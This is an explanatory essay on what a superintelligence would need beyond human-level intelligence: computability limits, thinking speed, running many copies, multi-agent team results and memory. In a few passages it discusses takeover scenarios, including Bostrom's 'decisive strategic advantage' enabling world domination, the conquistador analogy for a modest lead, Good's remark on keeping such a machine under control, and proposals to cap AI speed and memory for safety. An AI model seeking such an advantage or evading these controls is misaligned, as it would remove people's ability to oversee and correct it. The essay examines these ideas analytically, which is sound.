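# What a superintelligence would need beyond human-level intelligence: memory, speed and the limits of computation

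## What superintelligence means, and what computers need in order to think

A superintelligence is a hypothetical mind that far exceeds human performance across almost all intellectual tasks, including science and strategy. A pocket calculator outdoes every human at arithmetic, and in 2016 the program AlphaGo beat one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, but neither is a superintelligence because each can do only one kind of task. Superintelligence is usually measured against human-level intelligence, which means roughly the ability of a typical person across most intellectual tasks. In *From AGI to ASI*, a report from the AI company Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) judge that current AI models already beat people in many respects but are not yet general enough to count even as human-level.

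The best-known early definition of superintelligence comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

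Good had a finite machine in mind. He guessed that simulating every neuron of a brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron.

Much of the present use of the word "superintelligence" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Those fields cover wisdom and dealing with other people as well as creative work in science. The definition leaves open whether a superintelligence is a computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and whether it has any conscious experience. It excludes companies and the scientific community, which can do things no individual can, because Bostrom did not count them as intellects and because they do much worse than one brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold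 a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* uses a looser definition, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018, *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*).

The same book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is a large number of smaller minds that together far outperform any current thinking system across many very general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks much better, roughly as a person thinks better than a chimpanzee. Speed and the number of minds are easy to measure, but there is no agreed unit for quality of thought, which causes much of the difficulty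 in this subject.

### Steps and stored information

A computation is a series of small steps performed on stored information. To multiply 47 by 36 on paper, for example, a schoolchild multiplies 7 by 6, writes down the 2, carries the 4, and continues, with each step depending on digits already on the page. Most adults know these rules but fail without the paper. With paper, they can do a much longer multiplication in an hour than in a minute. Because the steps take time and the intermediate results take up space, the two obvious ways to make a machine compute more are to increase its speed, the number of steps it performs each second, and its memory, the amount of information it can store and retrieve.

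The same two quantities give a crude way to compare machines with brains. In 1998 Bostrom multiplied about 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal, and got roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated 10¹⁴, a thousand times lower, from the known performance of the retina. Bostrom thought memory would be no harder to supply than speed, and probably easier. Good estimated that a person cannot learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime, which even the computers of the 1960s could store, and thought the hard part was recalling the right item at the right moment.

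To study exactly what computation can and cannot do, theorists use a simple model that Turing described in 1936. A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. At each step the machine is in one of a fixed number of internal conditions, called states. The rule for that state and the symbol under the head determines what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. According to Turing's thesis, this model covers every calculation that anyone can carry out by a mechanical, step-by-step procedure. *Turing machines* (Tamburrini, 1998) explains that the thesis allows a theorem about the limits of these machines to apply to computing agents in general.

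A finite-state machine has states and rules but no tape, so its memory is fixed. Two states are enough to tell whether a row of coins of any length contains an even number of heads, because the machine only has to switch between "even so far" and "odd so far". But no fixed number of states is enough to check that every opening bracket in a formula of any length has a closing partner. A machine with two million states that reads a long run of opening brackets must return to an earlier state by the two-millionth bracket at the latest, and from then on it treats two different counts as the same. If it accepts every well-formed formula, it will also accept some badly formed ones. A Turing machine avoids this problem by writing the count on its tape.

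The difference between the two machines depends on the words *bounded*, *unbounded* and *infinite*, which people often use loosely. A notebook of 100 pages is bounded because it can never have more than 100 pages. A ring binder is unbounded if its owner can always add another sheet, though it holds a finite number of pages at any given time. An infinite notebook would already have endlessly many pages in it.

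Textbooks usually give the Turing machine an infinite tape, but a finite tape that can be extended as needed is enough. The head starts on one square and moves one square per step, so after a million steps it has visited at most a million and one squares. Any calculation that finishes therefore uses a finite amount of tape, though the model sets no limit on that amount in advance.

No real computer has unlimited memory. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of working memory is, strictly, a finite-state machine, though its memory allows a number of states that is about 41 billion digits long. In a footnote to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) points out that the distinction between Turing machines and simpler machines disappears once inputs are finite, since a big enough look-up table could do whatever a Turing machine does. Ord also notes that computer scientists still find the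 Turing machine immensely useful. Nobody could write out a table that size. A real machine's memory is limited at any moment, but its owner can add another disk, and engineers keep raising the limit.

### Four ways for a question to defeat a machine

A machine may fail to answer a question for largely unrelated reasons. Genewein and colleagues list logic, computational complexity, physics and ignorance as separate limits on any superintelligence, which they describe as neither omniscient nor omnipotent. Confusing these limits leads to mistaken arguments about superintelligence, because the remedies differ.

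A yes-or-no question is *undecidable* if no program can answer it correctly for every input. One example is whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. Turing's 1936 work implies that no checker can get this right for every program and input, though a good one might handle nearly all the programs people actually write. More time or memory would not make a perfect checker possible, because the standard definition of computability already allows unlimited amounts of both. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* explains, when a function is uncomputable, computing machines lack the means to compute it at all.

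**The answer takes too long.** A removal firm has 100 boxes of different weights and two lorries, and wants to split the load as evenly as possible. There are about 6 × 10²⁹ ways to do it. A computer that checked a billion billion of them every second would need some 20,000 years, and each extra box would double the wait. A correct program for this problem is only a few lines long and would eventually finish, so this differs from the freezing problem, though the two can overlap. A machine with fixed memory and no outside input must either stop or return to an earlier state and loop. An observer could therefore find out in principle whether it will ever stop, by counting its steps until they exceeded the number of possible states. For a laptop that number has billions of digits, so the check would take far too long to carry out.

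Problems that are slow to solve exactly can often be solved approximately much faster. For example, a computer can divide boxes between two lorries by assigning the heaviest box first, then the next heaviest to whichever lorry is lighter, and so on. This takes a fraction of a second and usually makes the loads nearly equal. Complexity limits are frequently worst-case limits, as Genewein and colleagues observe, and approximate methods often do far better in practice.

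The speed of light limits how quickly a superintelligence could act at a distance. Radio signals take between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the planets are. No mind on Earth, however fast, could move a rover on Mars out of the way of a rock that began to fall a second ago, and faster chips on Earth would not help. The computer that makes the decision has to be on the rover.

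**The data are missing.** Suppose 1,000 patients take a drug and 300 never report back. Of the 700 who do, 420 have recovered. The recovery rate among all 1,000 is between 42 per cent, if none of the missing patients recovered, and 72 per cent, if all of them did. With a million patients and the same proportions, the range would still be 42 to 72 per cent. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) shows that the width of this range equals the share of unobserved outcomes, whatever the sample size. More calculation on the same records cannot narrow the range. Narrowing it requires a different kind of data or an assumption about the missing patients, and a conclusion that relies on such an assumption is no more credible than the assumption itself.

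Some data can never exist. If a patient received treatment B, nobody can observe what treatment A would have done for that patient at that time. A well-run randomised trial gives a useful estimate of the average difference between two groups, but it does not show each patient's other outcome. The economists Dominitz and Manski see no sign that the current style of machine learning will outperform people at problems of this sort. Their judgement is about today's methods, and a more intelligent machine might well think of a measurement that people have missed, but it still could not find an outcome in records that do not contain it.

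### How far beyond people?

Nothing could be superintelligent if that meant answering every question or calculating without limit. Some questions are undecidable even for an ideal computer, and physics limits how much a real one can calculate. Theorists study an agent with unlimited computation, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, but it is a mathematical ideal that no computer can run exactly.

The definitions from Good and Bostrom require much less. They require only a machine that is far better than people, who are slow, forgetful and very finite. So a superintelligence need not be unlimited, and the question is what it must have instead. Good thought that anyone able to build a machine of ordinary human attainments could, "fairly probably", build an ultraintelligent one for double the money. Trazzi and Yampolskiy, writing about safety, proposed capping a general AI's speed and memory. One of their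 limits was 10 gigabytes of storage, on the grounds that a machine with more could keep a copy of Wikipedia permanently to hand and so become superintelligent in quality. This argument seems weak, because a person with a phone has much the same access and nobody calls the pair a superintelligence. Elsewhere they concede the more important point, that a machine held to human speed by its hardware could still think much better than a human.

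The definition of superintelligence matters most to arguments about catastrophic risk. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom, reconstructs his case as the claim that a system with a large enough intelligence advantage over everyone else would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a technological lead big enough for world domination, and would then determine the future. The critique objects that Bostrom never defines intelligence in a measurable way, which leaves the size of the necessary gap unstated.

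Other sceptics question how capable a superintelligence could become. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that extra computing power helps greatly with well-structured problems such as chess, coding and theorem proving, but much less with societies, markets and the weather, which are inherently uncertain. Computation alone would therefore be unlikely to produce the near-omniscience that the catastrophe scenarios assume. Ord, who takes the dangers of self-improving AI seriously, agrees that discussions of it sometimes assume omniscience or perfect rationality without saying so. Ord argues that an intelligence explosion might stall well short of the limits of intelligence itself because of the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data.

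This is a good objection to any scenario in which the machine foresees everything, but a weaker one to the argument from relative advantage. The undecidable questions, the speed of light and the missing patients constrain people just as they constrain machines, so they do not by themselves narrow the gap between the two. A general who cannot predict the weather a month ahead can still beat another general who cannot predict it either. The possible advantage depends on how far human ability falls short of the limits that bind everyone, and a list of limits is a poor guide to that. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that it is not easy to tell from their own list whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain.

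## Thinking faster and running many copies

Human thought is slow compared with the machines people build. A neuron signals to other neurons by firing, or sending a brief electrical pulse along a fibre. Most neurons fire a few times a second on average, and the fastest fire a few hundred times. The pulse travels at up to about 120 metres per second in well-insulated fibres and roughly one metre per second in thin, bare ones. A transistor in an ordinary chip can switch billions of times a second, and light in an optical cable travels at about 200,000 kilometres per second.

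Brains make up for slow parts by running many of them at once. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating how much arithmetic this amounts to. Reproducing the signals between neurons and the changes that make up learning would take between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. In a summary for Open Philanthropy, which published the report, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough to match the brain at its tasks. The range includes both of the older figures, Bostrom's 10¹⁷ and Moravec's 10¹⁴.

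Nvidia's H100 chip, on sale since 2022, does about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the modest precision AI software uses. By Carlsmith's middle estimate, a single chip has matched the brain's computing power for several years, and the biggest data centres hold hundreds of thousands of chips. Nobody knows how to run a human mind on one H100, so either the estimate is too low or we lack the right software.

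A brain's output is much slower than its internal activity. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister surveyed typing, movement, perception and memory, and found that people do all of them at around 10 bits per second, where a bit is one yes-or-no choice. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, the measure counts only choices that change the result, such as which key a typist hits but not how hard. A very fast typist produces about ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit.

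Language models read and write text in tokens, chunks of about three-quarters of a word. In 2025 the leading chat models typically wrote 50 to 200 tokens a second, and special-purpose chips pushed some models past 1,000. At four characters per token and one bit per character, 100 tokens a second is 400 bits a second, or forty times the human rate. Computer Weekly's *Advancing to the next frontier of AI* reports a 2026 forecast by Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, that cutting the delays between chips would let fairly large models run at 10,000 to 20,000 tokens a second. The higher figure would be about 8,000 times the human rate. These comparisons measure only the speed of the output, not its quality.

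### The advantages of being a computer

Bostrom's 2014 book lists the hardware advantages machines have over brains. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while the processors of the time ran at two billion cycles a second, ten million times as fast. Signals inside a machine can travel at the speed of light. The skull limits how many neurons a person can have, whereas a computer can be the size of a warehouse or larger. Machines can also store more, last longer, make fewer random errors and take in data from more sensors. Bostrom lists copying separately, as a software advantage, along with the ease of editing a program and sharing memories.

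Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds, chosen because they all grow with computing power. The first two are the speed of input and output (current models can read several books in seconds) and the speed of internal processing. The third is working memory and memorisation, which a later section covers. A digital mind can also move between computers, perhaps while running.

The remaining two, exact copying and shared experience, have no human counterpart. A copy of a program can include everything the original has learned and whatever it was thinking about when it was copied. Copies that then learn separately can pool what they have learned by averaging the changes to their internal numbers, whereas a person who has learned to ski can only describe it to others. However, Genewein and colleagues mention that a record of what somebody else did is sometimes not enough to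 learn how to act, so copies cannot learn every skill from a log.

Copying an artificial researcher would take far less time than training a human one. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping chips improving at their historical pace now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Each of those people needed years of training. A company with one good artificial researcher could run 20 copies of it within hours by pausing other computing work, or within weeks by installing more hardware.

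### Nine years in a working day

*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a deliberately cautious estimate of how fast a machine could think. Transistors switch billions of times a second and neurons fire about a hundred times a second, a ratio of at least ten million. Even if doing the work of one firing took 1,000 transistor switches one after another, the machine would think 10,000 times faster than a person.

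The argument is about what today's transistors could do if arranged well, not what current AI does. A model that writes 100 tokens a second spends ten milliseconds on each, long enough for a transistor to switch ten million times or more. According to Dally, most of the delay in very fast systems comes from moving data, and the book does not claim to establish how many switches it takes to imitate a neuron deciding whether to fire. So 10,000 is a reasonable number for a thought experiment, but not a forecast.

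At 10,000 times human speed, a mind would do 80,000 hours of thinking in an eight-hour day. That is about nine years of thinking without sleep, or a forty-year career at 2,000 working hours a year. A book that takes a person eight hours to read would take it about three seconds. A cup knocked off a table would seem to take more than an hour to reach the floor.

### What thinking speed cannot shorten

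Most projects involve more than thinking. A team might spend 100 days developing a battery, 90 of them reading, calculating and arguing, and ten waiting for test cells to charge and discharge. If the team thought 10,000 times faster, the 90 days would shrink to 13 minutes. The project would still take just over ten days, so it would be only about ten times faster.

The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this argument in 1967 about machines with several processors, and engineers call it Amdahl's law. If a fraction *w* of a job cannot be sped up and the rest goes *s* times faster, the whole job goes 1/(*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*) times faster. However large *s* becomes, the overall speed-up never exceeds 1/*w*. The table gives the speed-up for a few cases.

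| Share of the project that must wait | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Thinking 10,000 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| One tenth | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 10 |
| One hundredth | 9.2 | 50 | 99 | 100 |
| One thousandth | 9.9 | 91 | 909 | 1,000 |

For the battery team, thinking ten times faster speeds up the work a great deal, but thinking a thousand times faster again does not even double the pace. Something similar may already be happening in AI research. In the sceptical essay *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), the futurist Ramez Naam cites OpenAI figures in which each researcher came to use 124 times as many tokens but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. Tokens are a poor measure of useful thought, though, and some of the extra ones may have gone into choosing better experiments.

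The share of time spent waiting can also change. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, said at the conference where Dally spoke that programming tools will need to be redesigned for AI agents, because today's tools were designed for people, who rarely mind how long a compiler takes to start. A five-second start would feel like 14 hours to a mind running 10,000 times faster than ours. Engineers can shorten that wait much more than they can shorten the time a crop takes to grow.

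Amdahl's law also describes how much sooner the *same* project finishes. The fast battery team has 274 subjective years during its ten days of waiting, which it could use to design a test that settles three questions at once, or to work on a thousand other projects. Its first battery would still arrive only ten times sooner, but it might be much better.

### Why copies are not the same as speed

Another way to get more thinking done is to run many copies of a mind at ordinary speed, as in Bostrom's collective superintelligence. Copies help only with work they can do at the same time. A thousand people looking for a lost dog can each search a different street. But in a treasure hunt where each clue gives the location of the next, a thousand runners finish no sooner than the fastest of them would alone, while one runner a thousand times faster finishes a thousand times sooner.

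It is not always obvious whether a task can be split among many copies. Finding out whether a million coins show an even number of heads can be split, although it seems to require going through the coins in order, because every head flips the running answer. A thousand copies could each take a thousand coins and report "even" or "odd". Combining the reports in pairs, then the results in pairs, until one answer remains takes ten rounds.

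In principle, a single fast mind can do whatever a team does by doing each member's job in turn, provided it can remember where each job stands, but a team cannot always match a fast mind. Companies still run teams of AI copies because buying more chips is easier than making a single chain of thought run faster.

Copies also have to avoid interfering with each other, and the number of possible pairs grows faster than the number of copies. Eight agents, meaning AI systems that work through a task in steps and use tools, can form 28 pairs, 32 can form 496, and 10,000 can form nearly 50 million. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had between one and 32 agents build web applications. The number of tokens used per agent was lowest at around eight agents and rose after that. This measure does not account for the quality of the applications, so it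 shows where coordination began to take more tokens per agent, but not which team size was best.

A central coordinator reduces the number of links between agents, but the agents then have to wait for it. The coding company Cursor had one agent resolve conflicting edits in a swarm, and this caused more delays than it removed. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, some agents also unknowingly built the same feature twice in different places. Cursor's new version has shared design documents and a neutral agent that settles disputes. It uses separate agents for planning and coding because, Cursor argues, a single agent tends to lose track of either the goal or the details on a long job. Cursor asked the old and new swarms to rebuild the SQLite database from its 835-page manual. Every configuration of the new swarm passed all the tests,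 while the old one got stuck in its own conflicting edits.

### What happens when AI teams grow

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest controlled comparison of single agents and small teams. It covers 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, each with the same total computing budget. On questions about company finances, a team with a coordinator succeeded 63 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for a single agent, because one agent could read the news while another read official filings. On a planning task from the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, and the worst succeeded 17 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for the single agent. Making an object in the game takes about three steps in a fixed order. The teams had one agent look up the recipe and another check the inventory,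 then spent their budget on messages between agents.

Across all six sets of tasks, teams did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents on average, but the results varied enormously. Teams rarely helped once a single agent could succeed about 45 per cent of the time.

Other experiments that gave teams and single agents equal computation also found no general advantage for teams. In a Stanford study described in The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute*, a single agent almost always matched or beat teams on multi-step reasoning, apparently because each handover loses information. Teams did better when the researchers badly corrupted the input text. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) found that a team only tied with one agent on simulated household chores, even when it used two to three times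 the computation.

Bigger teams can lose much more. *Silo-Bench* (2026) gives each agent one piece of the information and compares the team with a single agent that sees everything. Teams of two lost 15 to 49 per cent of the single agent's performance, and teams of 50 lost 80 to 100 per cent on the harder tasks. The test is harsh because the single agent has nothing to communicate, but it isolates the losses from communication. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), going from 10 agents to 20 raised the total output of most models but lowered their efficiency, from 99.8 to 73.2 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

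Many of these results come from models that learned to reason without other agents. OpenAI has since trained models in environments with other agents, and results from late 2026 look better for teams, particularly when time is short. *Avalon-M1* (2026) gave a single agent and an organisation of up to eight agents the same amount of time for research. The organisation won with 5, 10 or 20 minutes, although it could also use several times as much computation. It lost with three minutes because planning took up too much of its time.

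Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports a similar pattern for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5. Most of the gain came from going from one agent to ten. A hundred agents were far ahead after two hours, but teams of 10 and 30 caught up given more time. Ord estimates from recent OpenAI swarms that output grows as the number of agents raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. By that rule, 10,000 agents would work between 100 and about 630 times as fast as one.

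OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours, roughly a century of agent time, to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent AI there, credited less than a tenth of the breakthrough to using many agents and the rest to a very powerful model. He also said that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well, though nobody had paid to run the comparison.

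Some searches seem to divide almost perfectly among agents. When the AI company Anthropic had a coordinated swarm of agents look for security flaws in software, the swarm kept finding new ones at a roughly constant rate as it used more tokens. There is also some evidence that teams can do what individual agents cannot. Understanding AI describes a September 2026 paper from Microsoft Research and Berkeley in which a team finished a task that the solo agent failed entirely. It is too early to say from one task how common such cases are.

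### Would speed alone be enough?

Speed lets a system do more of what it can already do. Years ago, chatbots could already write faster than any person, but they were not superintelligent because they failed at too many tasks, regardless of speed. The question is whether a mind of at least human level becomes superintelligent once it runs fast enough or in enough copies.

There is a strong case that many fast copies of a human-level system would amount to a superintelligence. One benchmark that Genewein and colleagues suggest for superintelligence is beating tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a problem, and doing so in a tenth of the time. Twenty thousand experts would put in 200,000 years of work. Twenty minds running at 10,000 times human speed would do as much in one year, if the work were all thinking and the minds were as good as the experts. Genewein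 and colleagues find it hard to see how millions of much faster human-level systems could fail to count as superintelligent.

Speed can also lead to greater ability. A swarm that runs AI experiments may produce a smarter successor, although, as Understanding AI points out, the swarm itself does not get smarter. Brown doubts that this will make AI research a hundred times faster any time soon, but does not rule out a threefold speedup.

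*If Anyone Builds It* also argues that a strong lead in one or two respects may be enough for a decisive advantage, and cites the Spanish conquistadors as an example of a modest lead that achieved a great deal. The example is weaker than it looks, because much of the conquest was due to smallpox and local allies. But an opponent with hours to think for each second you have would be very hard to beat in any contest that depends on who reacts first.

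Extra time helps little once a mind has run out of ideas. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) followed 101 agents on a machine-learning task. Their average score was 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after twelve. The agents were pacing themselves for twelve hours, which, if anything, may have made the extra time look more useful than it was. Taking the better of two separate six-hour attempts gave 57.6, and a team of two that could share its work scored 57.4 in six hours. Luck explains nearly all of the gain from the two separate attempts, since scores varied by about 10 points from run to run and the better of two runs should therefore beat the average by about six.

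Naam concludes that adding agents increases speed much more than intelligence. On the hardest problems, scores tend to rise by a fixed amount, or less, each time the number of agents is multiplied by a given factor, so even a billion copies of today's models might make few conceptual breakthroughs. This is a fair reading of the experiments, but they tested models whose internal numbers stay frozen while they work. A scientist who spends ten more years on a problem learns new things, whereas an agent that has been stuck for six hours will have changed little after twelve.

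Whether speed is enough depends on who is sped up. A copy of a first-rate scientist running 10,000 times faster would probably meet Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, at least for work that needs no laboratory. It is much less clear that a copy of a typical person would, since some problems may need insight that extra time does not supply. Either copy would also need a better memory than people have, because an eight-hour day at that speed would contain about nine years of thinking.

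## How much memory a superintelligence would need

A mind that did nine years of thinking in a working day would have to store the results somewhere. It would need working memory for its current thoughts, long-term storage for facts and skills, and a way to keep learning from what it did. People have very little working memory but learn all the time, while today's AI systems can hold much more in working memory but learn little from what they do.

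### How much people remember

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put the span of immediate memory at about seven items. Nelson Cowan later estimated about four for people who cannot rehearse or group the items. The size of an item depends on what the person knows. The digits 1, 0, 6, 6, 1, 9, 4, 5 are eight items to most small children, but two to anyone who recognises 1066 and 1945 as the dates of the Battle of Hastings and the end of the Second World War. Four items therefore do not correspond to a fixed number of bits, and expertise lets people hold more information in working memory without increasing the number of items it can hold.

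Long-term memory is a little easier to measure. The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated in 1986 that an adult retains about 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes. He worked partly from experiments in which people read text or looked at pictures and then took tests. Their results suggested that they stored one or two bits a second, which comes to roughly that total over a lifetime after allowing for forgetting. By this estimate, a 128-gigabyte phone could hold what a thousand people remember. The estimate also fits Good's guess of ten million statements in a lifetime, if each statement takes 100 bits, or about 100 characters of English.

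The brain seems to have room for far more than Landauer's figure. In 2015 Thomas Bartol and colleagues measured synapses, the junctions between neurons, in a tiny block of rat hippocampus, a region important for memory. When one neuron had formed two synapses on the same branch of another, the two were nearly the same size. They matched closely enough that a synapse could have about 26 distinguishable sizes, which would let it store about 4.7 bits. A human brain has around 10¹⁴ synapses, so it could store almost 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, about half a million times Landauer's figure.

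The two numbers measure different things. Landauer counted what people could show they had learned, while synapses also have to store how to see, walk and speak, and many of them may hold the same information. Landauer speculated that people recall facts so flexibly because their brains have much more capacity than the facts require.

Both amounts are small for a data centre. Even the synapse figure, about 60 terabytes, fits on two large hard disks. Lack of storage is therefore a poor explanation for anything machines still cannot do. Good's view that the hard part is finding the right item at the right moment has held up well.

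### What AI systems hold in late 2026

A language model's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, is its closest equivalent to working memory. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a window of one million tokens for all four current Claude models, from Fable 5.2 down to the small Haiku 5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* specifications list 1,050,000 tokens, and AI Toolbox (2026) gives 1,048,576 for Google's Gemini 4 models. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, which a person would need some 50 hours to read and could not recite a page of afterwards.

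Advertised context lengths can overstate how much text a model uses. Meta advertises ten million tokens for Llama 4 Scout, but aicentral's *The million token models* mentions independent tests in which the model's recall got worse beyond one million. Finding a sentence in a long document is also easier than combining facts scattered through it. The four items in a person's working memory are ones the person is actively relating to one another, and nobody has a good count of how many facts a model can relate in that way. The million-to-four comparison therefore overstates the model's advantage, though the true ratio is unlikely to favour people.

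A language model's long-term storage is its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. DeepSeek-V3, an open model from the end of 2024, has 671 billion of them. At one byte each, they take up about 5 × 10¹² bits, which is 5,000 times Landauer's estimate and around one per cent of the figure for synapses. A model with search tools can also consult any disk its operators connect.

The machines are weakest at learning. Training sets their parameters, which ordinary use does not change. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* specifications list a release date of 1 September 2026 and training data that ends in June. Fable 5.2, released in November, has the same cutoff. OpenAI gives a cutoff of 30 April for GPT-6 Astra. Anything that happened after a model's cutoff, including its own work for users, reaches it only as text in the context window.

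Engineers work around the limited context window by having models write notes. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens, several times what its window holds, and produces better work by using its own notes. Notes work well for facts and plans but less well for skills. Updating the model's parameters during use would be closer to how people learn, but the same parameters store everything the model knows, so training on new material tends to damage old abilities unless engineers mix in old material. In practice, companies train a successor every few months and include the lessons in its training.

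Greater speed makes the problem more pressing. A model running at Dally's forecast of 20,000 tokens a second would fill a million-token context window in 50 seconds. In eight hours it would write 576 million tokens, or a little over two gigabytes of text, which any laptop can store. A person who spent nine years thinking the same amount would retain perhaps 25 megabytes, by Landauer's estimate. The model's difficulty would be deciding which one per cent to keep and finding it again later.

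### Whether general intelligence needs unbounded memory

There is a mathematical argument that no fixed amount of memory could be enough. A bit has two settings, so a machine with *M* bits has at most 2^*M* states. Like the bracket-checking machine described earlier, it must eventually treat two different counts as the same.

With three bits, for example, a machine has only eight states for the nine possible counts from zero to eight opening brackets, so at least two counts must share a state. If two and six share one, the machine will give the same answer for a row of two opening brackets and a row of six when each is followed by two closing brackets, though only the first row is properly closed. Extra memory only postpones the failure, because with *M* bits two counts must share a state by the time the machine has read 2^*M* opening brackets.

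The argument's next premise is that a *generally* intelligent machine must solve every instance of such a problem correctly, and its conclusion is that general intelligence requires unbounded memory.

The mathematics is correct, but the failures occur only at extreme nesting depths. Checking one kind of bracket takes only a counter, and an 89-bit counter could have counted one new bracket every nanosecond since the Big Bang. With two kinds of bracket, round and square, the machine must also remember the order in which they opened. A run of *k* opening brackets can come in 2^*k* orders, so the machine needs about *k* bits. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory could check brackets nested more than a hundred billion deep, which is deeper than anyone needs.

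People fail much sooner. Most readers give up on "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died," a grammatical English sentence with just two clauses nested inside a third. The added premise is therefore too strong, since it would disqualify people, the only clear examples of general intelligence we have.

A weaker version of the premise is more reasonable. Perhaps general intelligence requires the ability to handle any instance *given enough to write on*. Anyone with a pencil can sort out the rat, the cat and the dog, and could go on to ten animals with enough paper. Turing arrived at the Turing machine by imagining a human clerk with a fixed set of mental states and a supply of squared paper. On this reading, the mind can have a fixed memory as long as it can keep adding to its notebook and work out which page to read next. A language model that writes files to a disk meets this condition in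 the same sense as the clerk.

Even the notebook cannot grow forever, because physics limits how much information a region of space can hold. But the problems anyone meets are finite, so a superintelligence would need enough memory for those problems and a way to get more when it ran short.

### A trillion items against seven

Yampolskiy (2019) argues in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* that a superintelligence's memory and speed would be finite but would seem infinite to people. A machine that could hold a trillion items in mind, compared with a person's seven, would seem able to memorise without limit.

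Yampolskiy also argues that people would be unable to understand some of a superintelligence's explanations. For example, a mortgage lender's neural network might weigh a hundred facts about each applicant. A list of all hundred, with their weights, would be accurate but wouldn't help anyone understand the decision. Naming only the top two would be easy to follow, but the explanation would be false because the other 98 also affected the decision.

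To support the claim, Yampolskiy draws on automata theory, the study of abstract machines, which computer scientists classify by the kind of memory they have. A finite-state machine cannot check whether brackets match if they can be nested to any depth. A machine with a stack, a pile of notes where it can read only the top one, can do this. But it cannot, for example, check for a run of *a*s, then *b*s, then *c*s, all of equal length. A Turing machine can do both. Yampolskiy compares people to the simpler machines and a superintelligence to the more complex ones, and concludes that in practice the two are "not in the same class of automata".

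The theorems show that an unaided person will meet structures too large to hold in the head, and that a machine with more memory will manage some of them, but they do not show a difference in kind. The bottom class has a fixed memory, however large, while the next has one that can always grow. A machine that holds a trillion items is therefore a finite-state machine, as is a person. If each had a notebook, both would move to a higher class. Yampolskiy partly concedes this when he adds that people belong to the same class if they have infinite time. The theorems also concern yes-or-no verdicts on strings of symbols, so applying them to understanding is only an analogy.

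The remaining difference is one of degree, but it could be enormous. Someone who checked a trillion-step argument at one step a second would need almost 32,000 years. If the argument had no shorter version, Yampolskiy's practical conclusion would follow, because the person would die before reaching the end. But many long arguments do have shorter versions. Mathematicians follow proofs of several hundred pages by breaking them into lemmas, each of which becomes a single item in working memory once they have understood it, as 1066 does. Nobody knows how much of a superintelligence's reasoning could be broken up this way.

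### Trading memory for time

A machine can, to some extent, make up for a shortage of memory by taking more time. A child who knows the times tables by heart does the opposite, using memory to save time when finding 7 × 8. A program can save memory by throwing away intermediate results and working them out again when they are needed. This takes longer because, as the computer scientist Ryan Williams told Quanta Magazine's *For Algorithms, a Little Memory Outweighs a Lot of Time* (2025), "You can reuse space, but you can't reuse time." The removal firm with 100 boxes is an extreme case. A program that tries every way of loading two lorries has to store little more than the weights, the current split and the best split so far, which take up a few hundred bytes, but it would still take 20,000 years.

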